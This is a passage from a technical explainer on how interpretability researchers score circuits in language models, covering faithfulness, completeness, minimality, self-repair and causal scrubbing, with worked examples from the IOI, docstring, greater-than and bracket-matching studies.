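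Both averages are 2.5, so faithfulness is exactly 1, and subtracting an empty-circuit baseline would not change it. But the model gets the fourth prompt wrong and the circuit gets it right, so the circuit does not reproduce the model's only failure. An investigator would notice this by counting agreement on the model's errors separately from agreement on its correct answers.

The score depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided, which gives 1 in this example. Dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives 0.44. The lower score is a sign that something is wrong in this case, but the second method is unreliable. On the IOI circuit it gave a much higher score than the first method, and Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Small denominators are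 a bigger problem for per-prompt ratios because a single prompt can have a margin close to zero even when the average margin is large.

The gap in logits on each prompt avoids this problem. In the example, the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the largest is on the failure. Reporting all the gaps, or at least their spread, also shows whether errors in opposite directions cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports the same pattern for circuits found with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier.

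### Looking for the worst case

Another way to avoid being misled by an average is to search for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. For each task, it pairs each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. On all million pairs, it resamples the connections outside the circuit and computes the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

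| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

These divergences are large. If the full model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean about one in 2.3 million. So even the IOI circuit's average is poor on this test, although the same circuit reaches 87% on the logit difference. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and the corrupted sentences differed in their objects and places as well as their names, so resampling removed more information and added more misleading information.

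The worst IOI cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hypothesize that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in these sentences. The dataset has only eight objects, so the circuit may do just as badly on untested ones.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not occur in the original prompt. From this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso infer that important components lie outside the circuit. But the replacement is at least partly responsible, since it supplied the wrong word.

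The greater-than circuit held up best, matching the model's top answer in all ten of its worst cases. Those cases had a predictable cause. They combined a late year such as 94, which few numbers can follow, with a corrupted prompt containing a very early year such as 01.

Researchers can search for the worst case only among the prompts they have sampled, but they can calculate how many prompts they need to bound a high percentile of divergence. If they draw 59 prompts at random, the chance that every one falls below the 95th percentile is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. The largest divergence in the sample is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The same calculation for the 99th percentile requires 299 prompts. Even the 99th percentile may be too lenient for rare failures. GPT-2 small made the IOI error on 0.7% of standard prompts, so a circuit could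 miss every error and still look good at the 99th percentile. An investigator who already has the failing prompts should test the circuit on those directly.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers could still use faithfulness to compare circuits if these choices changed every score by the same amount. Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness ranks circuits correctly.

Geng and colleagues began with published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models: IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and predicting the letters of an acronym. They also used ten small models trained to contain a known mechanism. From each reference circuit they made alternatives of the same size by replacing some components with an equal number from outside it. They swapped between one component and 75% of the circuit, made 30 random versions at each level, and kept every version however badly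 it performed.

Each circuit then got two scores. The first was faithfulness, measured by KL divergence on 100 prompts under resample, mean or zero ablation. The second was behaviour on 100 new prompts, always under resample ablation. For most tasks, the behaviour score was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. For greater-than, it was how often the completed year was valid. Two circuits count as misranked when the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse behaviour score.

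The table shows the share of edited-circuit pairs that are misranked. The number in brackets is the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness in those pairs.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
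| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Most ranking mistakes under resampling were small. The median loss over the four tasks was one percentage point, and 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs had a loss of five points or more. Under zero ablation the median loss was 14 points. In one of the small models with a known mechanism, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the true one in 72% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points.

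The mistakes also occur among circuits that automatic methods find. For the four pretrained-model tasks, Geng and colleagues ran four methods 30 times each and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. Under resampling, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2.0 points, so the errors were frequent but usually small.

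The strength of this evidence depends on how far we trust the second score. That score also comes from an ablation test, so the high reversal rates under mean and zero ablation partly reflect differences between those methods and resampling. KL divergence and answer agreement also measure different things, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer and a large one can leave it the same. We should therefore expect some reversals even when both scores work properly. The large losses under zero ablation are harder to dismiss, particularly where the true mechanism was known and lost.

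Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. The circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes how the components behave. One circuit may therefore score higher than another because the replacements disrupt it less, even if it doesn't explain the model better. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections per pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection ranked the circuits correctly on both the prompts used for the search and new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The result supports their explanation, but a search of this kind could probably reverse some correct rankings too.

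### Choosing a protocol

Using the same protocol in every paper would make scores comparable, and part of that protocol is easy to justify. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers ablate connections if they describe a circuit as a set of connections, and respect token positions if they specify them. The replacement value is harder to standardize, because zero and mean ablation test different claims. A fixed rule can also fail on new data, as "take the next prompt" did for Gao and Gao. Geng and colleagues found misranked pairs even when both scores used the same kind of resampling.

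A second response is to report several ablations. The CircuitKIT library by Seth and colleagues offers zero, mean and position-by-position mean ablation and scores each separately. It keeps negative scores instead of cutting them off at 0, and marks the result as invalid when the denominator is close to zero. If a circuit scores well under every method, its score doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of method. If the scores differ, the pattern can be informative. For example, a high score under mean ablation and a low one under zero ablation suggests that the circuit relies on information that stays the same across the prompts. Averaging the scores would hide these differences.

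A worse circuit can score better even when several metrics agree. Geng and colleagues compared automatically found circuits for the four pretrained-model tasks, and in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons the worse circuit scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference. In 144 of these, it was worse by at least five points.

The third response is to learn the replacement values with Li and Janson's optimal ablation method. Mueller and colleagues use a version of it in their benchmark, fitting the values for up to 1,000 steps and stopping early if the loss on separate prompts no longer improves.

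Researchers fit the constants for optimal ablation separately for each component, so the constants may not work well together when the whole complement is replaced at once. That may be why the IOI circuit scored lower under optimal ablation (90.6%) than under mean ablation (95.6%) in tests by Zhang and colleagues, even though optimal ablation is meant to be the most lenient method. Optimal ablation also doesn't prevent cancellation between prompts, because researchers still average the resulting scores.

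The loss used to fit the constants also matters when the target is a failure. Li and Janson fit them to the full model's predictions, while Mueller and colleagues use the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task's text. If that text contains the correct answers, fitting favours constants that help the model answer correctly, which could erase the error an investigator wants to reproduce. Fitting to the model's own predictions avoids this, but if the model fails on only 0.7% of the prompts, its successes will almost entirely determine the constants. An investigator would need to fit the constants on prompts where the model fails and test the circuit on other failures of the same kind.

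## Completeness and minimality: what the circuit leaves out and what it does not need

A circuit can match the full model perfectly when it runs alone and still be only one of several routes to the same answer, in which case disabling it would leave the behaviour intact. Faithfulness can't reveal the other routes, because researchers measure it with the rest of the model ablated. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two further tests. Completeness measures whether the circuit leaves out anything the model uses for the behaviour, and minimality measures whether it contains anything the behaviour doesn't need.

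### The backup heads

A check on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small showed the need for a completeness test. To make sure they had found every Name Mover Head, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew of together. These heads copy the right name to the output, so the model should have lost most of its ability to do the task, but its logit difference fell by only 5%.

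Other heads had taken over. The researchers measured which heads now affected the output directly and named eight of them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four behave much like the Name Mover Heads, and the rest follow other patterns, such as copying both names equally. The two Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the correct name's logit, now lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it.

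The backup heads contribute little while the Name Mover Heads are working, so a circuit can omit them and still be faithful, as the 13-head "naïve" circuit did. The omission becomes apparent only when researchers ablate the Name Mover Heads in both the circuit and the full model, because the circuit can then no longer copy names, while the full model still can.

### The two definitions

Completeness extends this comparison to every part of the circuit. Let K be any subset of the circuit C, and let C∖K and M∖K be the circuit and the full model with K ablated. The incompleteness score for K is

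|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

where F is the average logit difference. A circuit is complete if this score is small for every possible K. In other words, the circuit and the model should be equally good at the task, and should remain so whatever parts of the circuit the researchers remove from both.

If K is empty, the formula reduces to |F(C) − F(M)|, which Wang and colleagues use to measure faithfulness. If K is the whole circuit, it becomes |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, the difference in F between the model with everything removed and the model with only the circuit removed.

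Minimality concerns single components. A circuit is minimal if, for every component v in it, there is some subset K of the other components for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The researchers first remove K, then remove v as well, and measure how much the second removal changes the circuit's performance.

The minimality test first removes a set K of other components from the circuit, because components can stand in for each other. Suppose a circuit contains two identical routes to the answer, and either is enough. Removing a component from one route changes nothing while the other still works, so every component looks unnecessary when tested alone. If K is the whole of the other route, removing the component as well destroys the behaviour.

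### Searching for the subsets

A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each incompleteness score requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K instead:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the S-Inhibition Heads.
- They built subsets greedily. At each step, they drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and added to K the one whose removal had the largest effect.

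Random subsets and whole classes gave small incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. These subsets contained heads from several classes. One consisted of two Name Mover Heads, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. The researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

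The naïve circuit did clearly worse than the 26-head circuit in the tests that removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, which is the main evidence for including the extra heads. Under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. The published algorithm may also have missed worse subsets, because it picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own logit difference rather than the one whose removal most widens the gap between circuit and model.

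Some of the published numbers also fit poorly with the small scores for whole classes. In the data for the minimality test, the circuit without its three Name Mover Heads has a logit difference of 2.11. Removing the same heads from the full model should lower its logit difference by 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, so the two differ by about 1.3. The figures may come from different runs, since the intact circuit's logit difference is 2.62 in the minimality data, while the faithfulness result implies 3.10.

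For minimality, the researchers chose K by hand for each head, usually from the head's own class. The table gives four examples, and its last column shows shares of the full model's 3.56.

| Head tested (v) | Heads removed first (K) | F(C∖K) | After also removing v | Minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Name Mover Head | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| An S-Inhibition Head | The other three S-Inhibition Heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
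| A Negative Name Mover Head | The other Negative Name Mover Head | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| A Name Mover Head | The other two Name Mover Heads | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |

All 26 heads scored at least 1%. Two backup heads scored lowest, each changing the logit difference by only 0.04. The Name Mover Head in the last row still counts as needed, even though removing it improved the circuit, because the score measures only the size of the change.

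Completeness is a claim about every subset, so one bad subset refutes it, and a search that tests only some subsets can't establish it. Minimality requires only one suitable subset for each component, so a search can establish it, but failing to find such a subset doesn't prove that the component is useless. A "complete" circuit is therefore one for which nobody has yet found a bad subset, and the strength of that claim depends on how thoroughly researchers searched.

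### Removing the whole circuit

Many researchers avoid the search by testing only what happens when they remove the entire circuit from the model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, divide what survives by the full model's performance:

completeness = F(M∖C) / F(M)

Here F is the probability of the model's predicted word. Subtracting the empty-circuit baseline from both values, as in the normalized faithfulness ratio, gives

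completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose again that the full model's logit difference is 4.0 and the empty circuit's is 0.5. If removing the circuit from the full model lowers its logit difference to 1.2, the normalized score is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.20, so 20% of the behaviour survives. The plain ratio would be 1.2 / 4.0 = 0.30.

**A perfect completeness score is 0, not 1.** A score of 0.9 sounds good but means that 90% of the behaviour survives without the circuit. Other papers use scales on which higher is better. For example, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also removes the circuit, but reports how far the output moves from the full model's. A report that gives a completeness score should include the formula and state whether higher or lower is better.

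A score near 0 doesn't show that a circuit is specific to the behaviour, because damage to anything the model relies on can produce one. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP layer after the first, GPT-2 small's logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1. If someone proposed those layers as the IOI circuit, the plain ratio would be −0.31, past the ideal score of 0.

### Three toy mechanisms

Faithfulness and the simpler completeness score depend on how the parts of a mechanism combine. Each mechanism below has two parts, A and B. Its output is 1 when both are present and 0 when both are absent. The proposed circuit is A alone.

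| Mechanism | Output of A alone | Output of B alone | Faithfulness of {A} | Completeness of {A} (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both parts are needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The parts add up (ADDER) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the OR mechanism, A reproduces the whole behaviour by itself, but disabling A changes nothing. Reporting only its faithfulness of 1 would make A appear to explain everything. In the AND mechanism, A has a perfect completeness score but does nothing by itself. In the ADDER mechanism, the two scores add up to 1 and can be read as shares of the behaviour.

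Under Wang and colleagues' definition, {A} is incomplete in all three cases. For the OR mechanism, the incompleteness score is 1 when K is {A}, because the circuit is then empty while the model still has B. For the AND mechanism, it is 1 when K is empty, because A alone doesn't match the full model. For the ADDER mechanism, it is 0.4 for both choices of K.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) describe these cases in terms of sufficiency and necessity. A redundant circuit is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, while a circuit that performs one indispensable step is necessary but not sufficient. They looked for both properties in the parts of a language model that predict the next word from the current word alone. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the word embeddings were enough to imitate these predictions closely when the rest were set to zero. Removing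 such parts from the full models badly damaged their general performance.

The sum of faithfulness and completeness roughly indicates the mechanism. It is 1 if the contributions of the circuit and its complement add up, above 1 if they duplicate each other, and below 1 if they depend on each other. But a mixture of duplication and dependence can also sum to 1. If half of a behaviour comes from an OR mechanism and half from an AND mechanism, and the circuit contains one part of each, both scores are 0.5, the same as for two parts that each add half. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look inside the circuit.

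### Finding AND, OR and ADDER connections

Chen and colleagues patch activations in both directions and use the disagreements between the two to classify connections. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run, and denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run.

As Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit illustrates, noising one connection at a time finds connections that a component needs together (AND) but misses those that can replace each other (OR). Denoising one at a time finds the OR connections but misses the AND ones. If the effects of two connections add up (ADDER), noising and denoising each find both.

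Chen and colleagues therefore find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then sort the connections:

- A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND group.
- A connection found only by denoising belongs to an OR group.
- A connection found by both belongs to an ADDER group.

Most circuit-finding methods use noising alone and therefore miss OR connections to some degree. ACDC discards the first of two OR connections it tests because removing it changes nothing, then keeps the second, which has become essential, so the search order determines which one survives. Edge Pruning also keeps only one, and its random starting values determine which. EAP finds neither, because it estimates each connection's effect from gradients while all the others are intact. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a one-layer toy model built to compute each of the three functions.

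Looking for the smallest possible circuit makes it more likely that a search will omit part of the mechanism, whether it optimizes faithfulness or completeness. The smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR group, since a second adds nothing. When completeness is measured by removing the whole circuit, the smallest perfectly complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND group, since removing one disables the group.

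Chen and colleagues combine the two directions by adding the errors from noising and denoising and looking for a circuit that makes the total small. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, the greater-than task, and a task in which the model chooses a pronoun that agrees with the subject, such as "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". They compared the three methods using circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections.

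Removing a combined circuit damaged the behaviour more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete. The difference was largest for EAP. On average, combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful, and circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a clear gain in faithfulness it is hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones. This is less of a drawback than it sounds because a missing OR connection wouldn't lower faithfulness.

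The combined circuits were also more consistent. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, pairs of noising circuits disagreed on about 90 more connections than pairs of combined circuits for Edge Pruning, 22 more for ACDC and 5 more for EAP. So some of the variation between runs of the same method probably comes from arbitrary choices among connections that can replace each other.

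The classification itself is less secure. In one check, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two AND connections had no more effect than removing one. But the method labels a connection "OR" partly because noising it alone has no effect, so only the results for removing two connections test the labels in a new way.

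The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER connections that the denoising circuit is too small to contain, and the method labels these as AND. Chen and colleagues deal with this by making the two circuits about equal in size. But when two circuits are the same size, the number of connections found only in one always equals the number found only in the other, so the method finds as many AND connections as OR connections whatever the model contains. It can therefore suggest which connections are redundant but can't measure how common redundancy is.

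The groups match what researchers already knew about the IOI circuit. AND groups mostly join heads with different functions. For example, an Induction Head needs input from both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head. OR groups mostly join heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head.

### Self-repair

The takeover by the Backup Name Mover Heads is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages robustness. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer makes another compensate even in models trained without dropout, which is evidence against dropout as a general explanation.

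Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the correct word's logit. If nothing later in the model reacted to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly the change in the direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

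Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has compensated for 60% of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

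Some self-repair comes from layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size before the transformer computes its logits. Ablating a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation scales everything up by 2%. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the scaling raises to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21 even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

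Self-repair can also occur when ablating a component stops later components from counteracting it. Suppose one component raises a logit by 1.0, and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the first also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons in the final MLP layer often accounted for much of the self-repair, but these neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the words where the model compensated most for that head.

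Self-repair complicates all three scores:

- **Completeness.** If a behaviour survives the circuit's removal, the complement may have been contributing all along, or it may have started only after the ablation. The score is the same in both cases. To separate them, researchers can measure the complement's direct effect in the intact model, as Wang and colleagues did for the backup heads.
- **Minimality.** Ablating one component at a time makes it look less important than it is. Removing its substitutes first, as the definition allows, corrects this only if the researchers know which components they are.
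- **Faithfulness.** Ablating the complement may also shrink the residual stream and so inflate the circuit's logit difference.

Rushing and Nanda think that circuit analysis can tolerate much of the underestimation that self-repair causes. Researchers mostly need to know whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they will still be found even if their effects are greatly underestimated. The risk of missing a component is greatest when it is borderline, and on narrow tasks where repair may be complete. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the residual stream the most, or holding the layer normalization fixed during the ablation.

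The term "backup" may be misleading too. Rushing and Nanda report that on ordinary text the Backup Name Mover Heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They suggest that several heads in different layers can do the same job, and that once one has done it, its output keeps later ones from repeating it. On this view, the eight heads are ordinary name movers, but on the IOI task other heads have usually already copied the name. Some kinds of heads, including induction heads, don't seem to be repaired this way, so the explanation can't cover the whole model.

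### Two scores on the same 16 circuits

The testbed by Korznikov and colleagues shows how far faithfulness and completeness can diverge in practice. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on any word. This made the neurons, and therefore the parts of a circuit built from them, much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model, but the true circuit for any prediction remains unknown.

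They looked for circuits on 16 prompts, each with one strongly predicted next word. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. For each prompt, they ranked the neurons by their effect on the predicted word's probability and added them to the circuit one by one, up to 50. At each size, they measured faithfulness by setting all other neurons to zero, and completeness by setting the circuit's neurons to zero. Both scores are plain ratios of probabilities.

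| Predicted word | Neurons needed for faithfulness of at least 0.95 | Completeness at that size | Neurons needed for completeness of at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.198 | 11 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.905 | Not reached with 50 |
| read | 10 | 0.596 | Not reached with 50 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.606 | 37 |
| table | 19 | 0.008 | 4 |
| cry | 15 | 0.009 | 3 |

For "mirror", three neurons reproduce 96% of the probability, and removing them leaves 90.5% of it. The two scores sum to almost 1.9, close to the 2 that the OR mechanism gives. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. Another possibility is that the attention heads, which keep running in both tests, predict "mirror" fairly well without any neurons. Subtracting an empty-circuit baseline would show how much of the prediction the heads produce.

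Korznikov and colleagues conclude that faithfulness saturates faster than completeness as a circuit grows, but by their thresholds this is true for only 6 of the 16 prompts. On nine, completeness reached 0.2 before faithfulness reached 0.95, and on one, both reached their thresholds at the same circuit size. Among the circuits that reached each threshold, the median size was 12 neurons for faithfulness and 10.5 for completeness.

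A completeness of 0.2 is a much looser standard than a faithfulness of 0.95. Allowing the same 5% shortfall on both seems to strengthen the conclusion that circuits that reproduce a prediction are usually too small to account for everything that supports it. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits have a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only four have a completeness of 0.05 or less. The pattern varies a good deal between prompts.

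### Objections to the definitions

Testing every subset would not solve all the problems with the original definitions of completeness and minimality. Niels and Iván constructed cases in which the definitions give results that conflict with the ordinary meanings of those words.

Their first objection is that completeness includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty. An unfaithful circuit is therefore always incomplete, and the incompleteness score alone doesn't show whether the circuit is missing a component or contains a harmful one. Reporting the score for an empty K separately from the largest score for other subsets would help.

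Niels and Iván also describe a model in which component A does the task perfectly, a second component always outputs +1, and a third always outputs −1, so the last two cancel. If only one of those two is present, the output is wrong. The circuit made of A and the +1 component is incomplete by the definition, because it doesn't match the model. Removing the +1 component leaves only A, and this smaller circuit is complete.

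The same model shows a problem with minimality. The circuit with all three components is faithful, complete and minimal, since removing any one of them breaks it. But A alone also passes all three tests. The definition of minimality only considers removing components one at a time from what is left, so it misses that the other two can be removed together. Niels and Iván propose testing every subset for minimality as well, which would again require as much computation as the full search.

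Minimality also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. If they treat the +1 and −1 components as a single unit, that unit contributes nothing and the full circuit isn't minimal. Splitting the unit in two makes the same circuit minimal, so the finer division unexpectedly hides components the circuit doesn't need.

These examples assume zero ablation. Mean ablation would leave the constant components at +1 and −1, so ablating either would have no effect and the minimality test would reject both. But two components that cancel each other with values that change from prompt to prompt would cause the same problem under mean ablation.

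The original definition requires a complete circuit to contain every backup component, and Niels and Iván see arguments for and against that requirement. For a model failure, whether to include a backup head depends on the investigator's aim. A backup head that contributed nothing to a wrong answer doesn't belong in an account of how the model produced it. But if the aim is to stop the model from giving that answer again, leaving out the head could be a serious mistake, because it may take over as soon as someone disables the others.

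## Loss recovered and influence traced: scores for whole explanations

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality test a list of components, but researchers usually also claim to know what the components do, for example that one head counts brackets and another copies names. Causal scrubbing tests such claims. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The method gives the whole explanation one score, the share of loss recovered.

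### How causal scrubbing works

A claim about what matters to a component implies that the rest of the input can change without affecting it. If a head only detects whether a sequence starts with an opening bracket, then its output on one sequence that does could be replaced with its output on any other without hurting the model's performance. Researchers make such replacements throughout the model and measure how much its performance drops.

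Take a small model that receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C does nothing relevant. The test has six steps:

1. Draw the model as a graph of computations, draw a second graph of what it supposedly computes, and match the nodes.
2. Pick a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
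3. Work backwards from the output. For each component in the hypothesis, pick a random input on which it should compute the same result as on the reference input. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
4. For each component that supposedly doesn't matter, such as C, pick any input at random.
5. Do the same for whatever feeds into each component. Only the first number should matter to A, so the second and third numbers that A receives come from another random input.
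6. Run the model with all these replacements in place, compute its loss against the correct answer for the reference input, and average over many draws.

If a hypothesis only named a circuit's components, the test would stop at step 4 and amount to resample-ablating everything outside the circuit. The other swaps test what the components compute. All the replacements happen in the same run, which combined up to 51 different inputs for one of Redwood's hypotheses.

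### The loss-recovered formula

Researchers then compare the scrubbed model's loss, L(scrubbed), with the full model's loss, L(model), and with the loss of a baseline that represents having no explanation.

loss recovered = (L(baseline) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(baseline) − L(model))

Loss recovered has the same form as the normalized faithfulness ratio, with loss as the measured quantity, so it can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

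The name "loss recovered" is confusing when the target is a failure, because a good explanation must then reproduce a high loss. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30, while a baseline that guesses evenly between two answers has a loss of 0.69. If the scrubbed model has a loss of 2.00, the score is (0.69 − 2.00) / (0.69 − 2.30), or 81%. This means the scrubbed model reproduces 81% of the rise in loss above the baseline.

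### Bracket matching

Chan and colleagues first tested a three-layer transformer that decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A balanced sequence has as many opening as closing brackets and never closes a bracket that it hasn't opened. The model was right on 99.99% of random sequences, with a loss of 0.0003.

The explanation centred on three attention heads. Two supposedly check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and the third that the nesting depth never becomes negative. This explanation recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the claim that the first two heads also check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket raised the score to 93%.

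They then made the explanation more specific by describing how the heads get their information. For instance, one early head supposedly computes the proportion of opening brackets, which the counting heads rely on. The score fell to 88% when they added these details for the counting heads, 84% when they added them for the nesting head, and 72% when they added both.

The vaguer explanation therefore has the higher score. At the extreme, the claim that the model as a whole computes whether the sequence is balanced scores 100%, because it permits no swaps inside the model. A loss-recovered score needs a description of how much the explanation specifies, just as a faithfulness score needs a circuit size.

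The 88% for the first version also shows how lenient the test can be. Most sequences that pass the count test also start with an opening bracket, so a slightly wrong description of the heads lowered the score only a little. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't distinguish them.

### Induction heads

The second test concerned induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. When a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", such a head attends to what followed the earlier "Durs" and copies "ley".

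The standard account of how this works was that a previous-token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head in the second layer compares the current token with these marks and copies the token whose mark matches. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from the other positions, and the match determines which values it copies. On the standard account, the induction head's query and values come straight from the tokens, and its keys come only from the previous-token head.

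The test used a two-layer model without MLP layers, on web text that ended in tokens where induction often helps. The full model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the two induction heads' output with their output on other texts. The percentages in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* are shares of this 0.053 gap.

| Hypothesis | Query only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
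|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, but where they attend doesn't depend on the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. As 1, but the query and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, but the previous-token head and three others run unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but for the query those three others act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

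The standard account looked fairly good when the researchers tested one input at a time, but it recovered only 35% of the loss when they tested all three together. Each refinement up to the third restored information that the previous version had wrongly discarded, for example by letting the heads match on several preceding tokens rather than one. The fourth scored lower than the third, but the researchers wanted it because it is more specific about what the first-layer heads do.

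The induction score of 35% is not directly comparable with the 72% for brackets, because the baselines differ. For brackets, 0% is the loss after randomly reassigning the model's answers to other sequences, while for induction it is the loss after disabling two heads and running the rest of the model normally. The standard account's 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The same account would have scored 99% if the baseline had been a model so damaged that its loss was 5.0.

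### What became of the method

Causal scrubbing influenced how researchers ablate more than how they score explanations. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), it made resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation. One of the researchers behind the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC also names causal scrubbing as an inspiration.

Few people adopted the full procedure. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, thinks this is because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad, and because the field puts little effort into checking faithfulness. It can also be slow, since the number of paths through a detailed hypothesis may grow exponentially with its size. Some researchers used it on small models, and one found that a published explanation of how a model does modular arithmetic held up well.

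The Redwood team gave up interpretability research a few months later, partly because of the low scores. Shlegeris still considers the metric the most reasonable available, but he doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of non-toy models. Not all his colleagues interpret the evidence that way, and the team tested only a few behaviours in small models.

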